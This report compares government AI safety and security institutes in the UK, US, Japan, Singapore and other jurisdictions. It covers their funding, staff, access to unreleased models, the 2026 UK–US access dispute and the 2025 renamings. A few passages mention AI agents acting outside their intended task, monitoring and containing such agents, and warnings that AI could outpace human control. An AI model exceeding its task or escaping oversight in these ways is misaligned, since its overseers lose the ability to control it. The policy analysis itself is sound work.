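A government can join a shared test with a few translators and reviewers, so taking part reveals little about what its institute could do alone. That depends on the institute's budget, on staff who can test models, and on whether developers give them access to unreleased models. Budgets, staff and access also help distinguish symbolic from substantive adoption, because a government that wants only the credit for an institute can stop paying for it after the announcement.

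### Reconciling the British figures

The UK institute is the best documented, but journalists and officials have given very different figures for its funding. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put it at £66 million per financial year. The £240 million often cited alongside it comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The two figures probably overlap, since £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. A column in Mint mentions both, and readers could easily add them by mistake.

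A third figure, £360 million, appeared in the New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. It is more likely a running total since 2023 than the sum of the £240 million settlement and the £120 million that the government added in October 2026, five months after the report. The taskforce's first £100 million and the settlement add up to £340 million, which is close, but the newspaper gave no breakdown.

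The October money is new funding, which the Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes as an "additional" £120 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, lists it separately from £165 million that goes to a biosecurity initiative, not the institute. Neither source gives the years the £120 million covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's funding from £66 million to about £96 million a year, and over three years to about £106 million. The budget would nearly triple only if ministers spent it all in one year.

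None of these sums includes computing power. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

The AI Security Institute's technical staff has also grown, from over 30 in an early description by the institute to over 100 by July 2026, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The New York Times put the institute's total staff at roughly 100, which is probably too low because the official count excludes the policy and operations teams. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year.

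The ministry also reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A minister had already told Parliament "over 30" in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so the figure is a minimum that officials have not updated, and it cannot be used to measure how fast the institute works.

### Checking the American figure

The US institute reportedly receives about $10 million a year, but the evidence is thin. TIME gave that sum for its initial funding, and the New York Times gave it again for 2026 without naming a source. Later articles may simply repeat it. A line in NIST's budget could confirm the figure, but until someone finds one, it is a plausible press estimate. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used, nearly nine times the reported US figure.

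The comparison probably understates what the American institute can do, because specialists employed by other agencies have helped with its tests. Its access to models has also widened while its reported budget has stayed the same. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

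### Thirteen jurisdictions compared

The table lists the budget, staff, access and published work of every jurisdiction discussed so far, as of December 2026. "Not established" means that evidence is missing, not that the value is zero, and the information may well be in a national budget or annual report. The gaps are largest outside Britain, so the table cannot be used to rank jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Money | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Published evaluations | Latest dated activity |
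|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66m a year, with £120m added in October 2026 | Over 100 | Yes, by voluntary agreement; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Many, alone and jointly | December 2026: test of two OpenAI models |
| United States | About $10m a year (press reports) | Not established | Yes, agreements with five developers | Two with the UK in 2024, and others alone | May 2026: three new access agreements |
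| Japan | Not established | About 30 staff in all, some part-time | Sought since July 2026 | None alone; ran models in one Network exercise | October 2026: workshop with Korea |
| Singapore | S$50m for the host centre from 2022 | Not established | Not established | Ran models in three Network exercises and one with Korea | June 2026: joint evaluation with Korea |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for one research programme | Not established | Not established | Ran models in one Network exercise and one with Singapore | October 2026: workshop with Japan |
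| Canada | C$50m over five years | Not established | Not established | No documented model runs; translation and review in joint tests | 2026: paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| France | Not established | Employed by member bodies; number not established | Not established | Ran models in one Network exercise | 2026: paper on testing with few resources |
| Australia | Not established | Still recruiting in 2026 | Planned through legislation | Ran models in two Network exercises before the institute existed | Autumn 2026: review of the Medicare incident |
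| Germany | Outside proposals of €60m to €75m or more a year | On loan from two agencies; number not established | Not established | Not established | August 2026: opening |
| India | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | January 2025: announcement |
| European Union | Not established | Not established | Legal power to obtain models | Ran models in one Network exercise | December 2026: help in enforcing a ban on AI-made sexual images |
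| Kenya | No institute confirmed | Four contributors to joint reports | Not established | Wrote ten tasks; no documented model runs | July 2025: third Network exercise |
| China (association) | No budget of its own in October 2025 | None of its own in October 2025 | Not established | None documented in its own name | July 2026: workshop in Shanghai |

### Indicators of substance

An institute with a small budget can do real work, and one with a large budget can spend it on conferences, so no single column settles whether an adoption is substantive. Five indicators together give a fairer picture:

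- Continuing money: the government has committed funds for several years to the institute's own work.
- Technical staff: the institute has people whose main job is to test models.
- Early access: its staff can examine at least some models before the public can use them.
- Checkable output: it has published evaluations with enough detail for other testers to find mistakes.
- Growth after launch: the government added money, staff or testing work at least a year after the founding.

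Growth after launch is the hardest of the five to fake, because it costs money and attracts little attention. All five measure effort, so an institute could meet them all without making any model safer. Most of the evidence on whether institutes make models safer comes from interested parties. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told the New York Times that companies strengthen their systems after his team reports a weakness. He is well placed to know, but only the companies could show what they changed.

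Britain, Canada and Singapore make a useful contrast because their strengths lie in different places.

Britain meets all five. It has had funding since 2023 and has a settlement covering several more years. It has over 100 technical staff and has had early access to many models, despite the interruption in 2026. Its published tests have exposed errors in its own work and in others', which is a good sign that they can be checked. The October funding came almost three years after the launch, under a different prime minister from the one who founded the institute.

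Before its institute opened, Canada pledged C$50 million over five years, so it clearly meets the budget indicator. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff test models, or whether they get early access to them. Staff reviewed answers in the joint tests, but there is no record of them running the models. Much of the money goes to university researchers, so the results may appear in academic papers that are not counted as institute evaluations. On this evidence, Canada has a funded research programme but unproven testing capacity.

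The amount Singapore spends on AI safety is not established, because its S$50 million grant predates the institute and also covered other work. Yet the institute's staff ran models in all three Network exercises and in a further evaluation with Korea two years after the designation, so it clearly meets the indicators for checkable output and growth. This work requires staff, so the missing staff figure reflects a gap in what Singapore publishes more than a lack of people.

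If the test were money alone, Canada would look more committed than Singapore. If it were published testing, Singapore would look far ahead.

### Judged against the size of the economy

Comparing absolute amounts favours large countries. The table below therefore shows the number of Network exercises, out of three, in which each country's staff ran models, divided by the size of its economy, using rounded figures for 2025.

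| Country | Economy (trillion US dollars) | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises per trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.55 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| France | 3.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Japan | 4.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| United States | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

Britain and Singapore tie on the number of joint exercises, but relative to the size of its economy, Singapore's count is about seven times Britain's. Australia also ranks above Britain on this adjusted measure, although it had no institute when its staff ran the tests. The United States falls almost to the bottom, partly because the count covers only joint exercises and leaves out other evaluations it has published.

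Britain's £66 million is roughly $23 for every million dollars of its GDP, Canada's C$10 million a year is about $3, and the American $10 million is about 33 cents. Canada spends a little less than the United States in absolute terms but about ten times as much relative to GDP. Britain spends about 70 times as much as the United States relative to GDP.

Figures relative to the size of the economy are the better measure of how seriously a government takes the task, but absolute capacity matters more for learning about models. Testing whether a model can attack a company network takes as much work in a small country as in a large one. Britain has much more absolute capacity than any other country in the table except the United States.

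### Access as a resource

An institute without legal powers needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and money alone cannot secure it. By spring 2026, Britain had more access to such models than any other government outside the United States. Its institute was the only non-American government body to receive Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

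The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the top models. Both accounts could be accurate if companies discuss their methods only in general terms.

During the summer the US government took more control over who could use the newest American models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a Commerce Department directive. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable systems, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

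Early in September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access. The company said the model was available only to a group of American organisations. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it in the same way, so this cannot be the whole reason. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee and noted that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It was reasonable at that point to treat one missing model as a single decision, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested waiting for the next launch to find out whether it was a policy.

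On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their newest models back from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

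The official said the request concerned the order of testing and did not exclude Britain permanently. But if the American review ends the day before a launch, British testers lose the weeks in which a developer could still fix what they find. It is unclear how many models Britain missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, described the episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model that anyone has named.

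On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the length of the interruption as 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story. The day after The Telegraph's report, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express.

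### What the dispute means for other institutes

Before September, observers of the voluntary system mostly worried that a company might refuse. The dispute showed that even a willing company may have to follow its own government's wishes. Narayan conceded that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that the institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan had already been asked about such a law in August and had defended the voluntary system without ruling legislation out. A law would strengthen the institute against a reluctant developer, because Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.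 It would have done much less in September, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers and Britain had no sale to forbid. If the American government objected, a developer might also leave the British market for a while. The EU AI Office has far stronger powers than the British institute, but it would face the same difficulty with a model sold only in the United States.

Having frontier developers at home therefore matters more than legal powers in this kind of dispute. The US institute has about a tenth of the British budget, but it needs no foreign government's consent to test the leading models. France falls in between, since INESIA could test the models of Mistral, a French developer, without US approval but would need American cooperation to test the most capable ones.

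Japan's plan to seek access through developers and foreign governments now looks less secure. If the White House was willing to make Britain wait, Japan has little reason to expect better treatment, since its institute is newer and has no record of early testing. The institute can still test models that companies have released, including open ones it can run on its own computers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the UK institute to develop work of this more independent kind. They suggest that it help British companies that test AI commercially, for instance by maintaining Inspect as a shared tool, and that it research ways to verify the identity and actions of AI agents. They admit that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit for the commercial role, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Some of the October money could pay for such work, but ministers have not said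 so.

### A cheap ticket to the Network

These indicators can make an institute look symbolic even when it does what its government wanted. A country that builds no frontier models might reasonably set up an institute with a few officials and a modest budget if a seat in the Network brings early information and some influence over common methods.

The argument that governments founded institutes to gain a seat in the Network is sound in principle, but it explains few of the actual cases. The Network admitted Kenya and Australia without an institute, so having one was not necessary. Canada promised its money before governments had agreed to work towards a network. China fits best, since it created its association partly to be considered for a seat, though it did not gain one. Australia might have founded its institute partly to keep its seat, but by then it was already running models in joint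 tests, which is more than membership requires.

### Secrecy and youth

An institute might also publish little because it keeps its work secret. The UK institute keeps much of its research for government agencies and companies. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given it early access, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Published evaluations therefore give only a minimum count of the tests done. But secrecy has not stopped the UK institute from publishing, and it cannot explain Japan's few publications, because Japan's institute was still building its own testing ability in March 2026. The Canadian and French institutes might have tested models confidentially. Publishing the number of tests, without naming the models, would settle this at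 little risk.

A recent start is a good explanation for Germany, whose institute had been open for about three months at the beginning of December 2026, and a partial one for Australia. It works less well for older institutes. The US institute published its first test of a new model a little over a year after it was announced. By December 2026 the Japanese institute had been open for almost three years and the Canadian one for two, both longer than the US institute needed. But the US institute had the advantage of developers at home, so Singapore is a fairer comparison. Its institute was running models in a joint test six months after its designation.

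### Whether weak bodies grow

Meyer and Rowan point out that staff may believe in an institution's stated purpose and make it real, which is a reason to be patient with weak institutes. The clearest support is Britain's institute, which grew from one experienced researcher to more than 100 technical staff. But it started with £100 million and the prime minister's backing, so it was never weak in the relevant sense. Institutes that began small are a better test. Japan's had not added staff by March 2026, and evidence of a larger team since then would strongly support the case for patience. The American institute's reported budget has not grown either, although more companies now give it access. Singapore's output has grown most visibly, from a joint test led with two larger partners to one that it arranged with Korea.

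Keeping its tests hard enough also costs an institute more each year, because models keep improving. In December 2026 the UK institute reported on "Zero Energy", the hardest cyber-attack exercise it had yet designed, in which a model must break into the simulated network of a fictional research company. Staff had spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the exercise the first time they used it, in just over five hours and without human help, according to The Jakarta Post. The network had no defenders and the testers had removed the usual safeguards, so the result does not show that the model could break into a guarded company as easily. But a new institute hoping to test the most capable models in 2027 would need harder exercises than the UK institute, with over 100 technical staff, had ready in 2026.

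## Who followed the British and American renamings of 2025

In February 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute, and four months later the American government dropped "safety" from the name of its own. These two institutes had done most of the early testing, so the renamings help show whether other governments were copying them. A government that founded an institute mainly because Britain and the United States had one would probably want to follow the change, whether or not their reasons applied at home.

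An institute's name and its work can change independently. Judging whether a country followed Britain and the United States therefore requires separate records of the institute's name, the tasks the government has set for it, and the work its staff have done.

### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

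Ministers gave two accounts of how much was changing. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the British approach to AI. In a written statement available from Parallel Parliament, Kyle wrote that these principles "will continue to be a driving principle" and that the team had always had these priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said that its focus "from the start has been on security", in remarks quoted by the technology news site DIGIT.

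Hogarth was mostly right. Malicious use, weak safeguards and loss of human control, three of the four areas the government set out in 2023, fit a broad idea of security. The fourth, harm to society such as discrimination and manipulation, lost most from the change. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would give up its focus on bias and free speech. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* added that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society.

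The government added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the national security agencies. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and the later record largely supports him. Its staff went on testing unreleased models and helped fund research on alignment, which has more to do with controlling AI than with preventing crime. The institute's government web page now gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That wording mentions neither security nor crime and would have suited the institute in 2023.

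### The United States chooses "standards and innovation"

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, he told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. He also made it industry's main contact in the government for testing.

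The 2023 plans had included guidance on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy for regulators considering new rules. None of these appears in NIST's summary of what Lutnick asked for. NIST also now described the centre's purpose abroad as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British and American mandates therefore both moved towards security and away from social harms, although the two governments chose different names for their institutes.

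The British government renamed its institute first, so the Americans could have copied the change, but they did not adopt "security" and also dropped "institute".

Testing continued under the new name. By CAISI's count, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that staff could see what the models could do without them. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with companies to reflect Lutnick's instructions, but it kept its access to their models. Most of the results are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests became narrower.

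The second American renaming followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers letters, reports and websites but not existing regulations and contracts. NIST gave its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), its new title within a day, though the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By 12 October the press was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order almost certainly explains the new name, but not why "innovation" now comes before "standards".

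This second change is a useful comparison because it changed only vocabulary and came from the most powerful government in the field. Two months later, the British institute was still called the AI Security Institute, and no other government is known to have renamed its institute to match.

### The Network and the consortium

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name after its members met in San Diego in early December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government called this a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without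 ‘safety’* (2025).

The old name no longer described the members well. Of the ten, only Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had a body with "safety institute" in its English name, and Australia's was two weeks old. The EU had a regulator, France had an institute for evaluation and security, Kenya's institute was unconfirmed, and Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. The new name also fits the members' joint work, which had mostly been comparing ways of running tests.

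American influence is still a plausible part of the explanation. The US institute hosted the meeting, and its government had spent the year removing "safety" from its programmes. A neutral title let the institute stay in the group without having to explain why it belonged to a network of safety institutes. Minutes or drafts from the San Diego meeting would show who proposed the change. Without them, the members seem about equally likely to have wanted to keep the Americans or to have wanted a more accurate name, and they may have wanted both.

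In February 2026 NIST wrote that the Network "was founded by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in November 2024", but no centre of that name existed then. Such rewriting is common after a reorganisation and is a reason to check institutional histories against documents from the time.

NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the new scope included AI-enabled science and the promotion of American AI technology. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

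The new consortium kept much of the old subject matter. Its six task groups included one on chemical and biological security and another on bias and the limitations of generative AI, so bias was still a subject a year after Lutnick's instructions. The consortium is part of the same agency as the centre, so its renaming was a follow-up by the same government and does not count as one government following another.

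### Names, mandates and work in the other countries

The table lists the three records separately for each jurisdiction discussed so far. The dates show when a name or task was last documented, since a website can change without announcement.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Stated mandate | Work on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Safety" until February 2025, then "Security" | Social harms played down and crime added in 2025; now the risks of advanced AI in general | Tests of unreleased models throughout; new team on criminal misuse |
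| United States | "Safety" until June 2025, then "Standards and Innovation"; "Super Intelligence" since autumn 2026 | Security, voluntary standards and help for industry; discrimination and privacy gone | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, few of them public |
| Japan | "Safety" in July 2026 | Broad, including fairness and privacy; tests of cyber abilities added in July 2026 | Guides for companies, a testing tool, one Network exercise |
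| Singapore | "Safety" in 2026 | From filling gaps in the science to driving national testing | Multilingual tests and tests of agents |
| South Korea | "Safety" in the law in force since January 2026 | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, cooperation abroad | Model tests, red-teaming, policy research |
| Canada | "Safety" in 2026; *sécurité* in French | No documented change | Research funding, review of joint tests, paper on disclosure |
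| France | "Evaluation" and *sécurité* since January 2025 | National security, support for regulation, reliability of models | One Network exercise, paper on testing with few resources |
| Australia | "Safety", chosen in November 2025 | Testing, support for regulators, shaping AI governance | Two Network exercises before its founding; review of the Medicare incident |
| Germany | "Safety and Security", chosen in 2026 | Technical advice without regulatory powers; cybersecurity first | No published tests |
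| India | "Safety" in January 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| European Union | AI Office, unchanged | Enforcement of the AI Act | Requests for information from August 2026 |
| Kenya | No institute confirmed | Not established | Test tasks and review for the Network |
| China (association) | "Safety and Development" in July 2026 | Dialogue with foreign institutes | Meetings and workshops |

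The United States is the only government known to have dropped "safety" from its institute's name after Britain did. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had also announced institutes by 14 February 2025, and none of these is known to have been renamed since. Australia and Germany chose names later, when both changes were already public. Australia used "safety" nine months after Britain had dropped it, and Germany used both "safety" and "security".

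### France came first

The French government announced its institute, with *sécurité* in the name, on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich. The same announcement set out the institute's members and its supervision by a defence secretariat. France is the only country that appears to have followed Britain, but French officials could have done so only if they had known of Britain's plans in advance, and nothing on record suggests that they did.

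The German word *Sicherheit*, the French *sécurité* and the Chinese *anquan* each cover both safety and security. A government using one of these languages could shift its institute's focus from safety to security without renaming it, so a change in the institute's tasks or supervising ministry is better evidence of a shift than its name.

### Germany took both words

Germany is the only country whose choice of name after February 2025 was probably influenced by Britain. Kira, the non-profit that lobbied for an institute, registered its proposal under the English title "AI Security Institute" in March 2025, a month after the British change. Bitkom, the industry association, used the same title in 2026, while the association of German AI companies asked for an "AI Safety Institut". The government adopted both the old British name and the new one.

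The double name also suited German administration, because one host agency handles security and the other safety. Pralle and colleagues write that the government was inspired by the British institute, but this split between agencies would explain the name just as well. The institute's second phase promises a wider remit, which includes passing security findings to business and civil society. That remit goes beyond the British security mandate of 2025 and is closer in breadth to the original idea.

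### Changes in tasks

Institutes' names may change slowly for practical reasons. South Korea's is written into a law. Britain kept the initials AISI when it replaced "Safety" with "Security", so partners who used the abbreviation had nothing to correct. Tasks are easier to change quietly, and a government that followed Britain might have moved its institute towards national security without renaming it.

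Japan is the best candidate for a country that followed the renamings, since its Cabinet added tests of cyber abilities to its institute's tasks in July 2026. The German National Security Council was also mainly concerned with cybersecurity when it acted in June. But both decisions came more than a year after the British change and within about three months of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. If the two governments had been following Britain, they would probably have acted in 2025, so a shared reaction to the announcement explains the timing better.

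Other institutes kept the subjects that Britain had played down. Japan's definition of safety still includes fairness and privacy, and Singapore still tests how models behave in different languages. Australia moved its institute towards supporting regulators, a role that neither the British nor the American government had asked its own institute to take on.

### Loss of control returns to the agenda

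Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Less than two years later, the institute he had renamed warned the prime minister that people might lose control of advanced AI.

The institute's directors gave the warning in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham's office published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".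 They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

They wrote when they did because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. If this went far enough, AI systems could improve themselves without human involvement, a prospect the institute said had come "a lot closer in recent months". The published quotations include no probability or date, and "highly uncertain" is a serious qualification. Still, a government's own testers, who had access to unreleased models, had raised the concern in writing with the head of government.

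The letter is better evidence of continuity inside the institute than of a new mandate. The government had listed loss of control among the first evaluations in 2023, and the institute's researchers evidently kept working on it under the new name. The larger change was that a prime minister, Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists his four principles: human control, openness by developers, independent oversight, and keeping the technology from "bad actors". Only the last would have fitted Kyle's announcement.

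The stated reasons for this shift were the pace of AI development and, in Burnham's evidence to the committee, a rise in cyber-attacks using AI, including one that had just disrupted the work and pensions ministry. Burnham and Kyle belong to the same party, so an election does not explain the shift.

The institute may also have moved within the government. The government's web page lists it under the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister, while the institute's own site still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One of the pages is presumably out of date. A transfer would matter more than the change of name because it would affect who reads the institute's findings first.

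### The American government begins to vet models

The American government also moved back towards examining models, without restoring the word "safety" to the centre's name. During 2026 it widened the centre's testing agreements, gave itself a say in who could use the most capable systems, and asked companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain did. By October the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

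The same report described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited months earlier to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The plan suggests the administration had come to see testing as useful to its own decisions, and it would also put the testers closer to officials with an interest in what they find.

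The centre was in poor shape for a larger role. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

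The claim about research needs a small correction. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It was still publishing guidance on how to test, even if it had stopped publishing its own test results, which matter more to people outside government.

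NIST has also taken up work that the old US institute would have classed as safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans voluntary principles for cases where highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training or evaluation. The renamed consortium is to get another task group, which will work on monitoring and containing such agents.

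Trump remained publicly hostile to binding controls. On the day he signed the order on vocabulary, technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. Vetting of models therefore grew while the official language became more enthusiastic. This is the reverse of the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organisation advertises more than it does.

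### Choosing between the explanations

The change of government best explains the first American renaming. Trump took office in January 2025, his commerce secretary had changed the centre's name and tasks by June, and the consortium followed under the administration's plan. But a change of government does not always lead to a renaming, since South Korea's institute kept its name after voters elected a president from the other main party in June 2025.

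Britain's reasons are less clear. Labour had won the general election seven months before the renaming and wanted AI to deliver economic growth. "Security" suited that aim better than "safety", which companies associated with regulation. American pressure may also have contributed. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's statement. Kyle announced the renaming in Munich three days later. The timing suggests a link, but a new team and an arrangement with the Home Office usually take longer than three days to prepare. Ministers may have had the change ready and found that it also suited Washington. A draft of the change from before Trump's inauguration would considerably weaken the case that American pressure contributed.

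American pressure is a poor general explanation for which countries renamed their institutes. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and for access to most of the leading models, so they had strong reasons to avoid annoying it, yet both kept "safety" in their institutes' names. Either the United States did not ask them to drop the word, or it did not care enough to insist.

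The results also count against one kind of emulation, in which governments copy a particular leader and follow when it changes course. Governments may still have emulated one another more loosely, if "AI safety institute" had become the accepted name for a body that a responsible government ought to have. Australia is the hardest case to interpret. Its ministers chose the name after both Britain and the United States had dropped it, and may have regarded it as the normal term by then. But Australian officials justified the institute by the country's signature of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. The Seoul statement uses the words "AI Safety Institutes", so a government that wanted to show it was keeping its commitments had good reason to use the same name.
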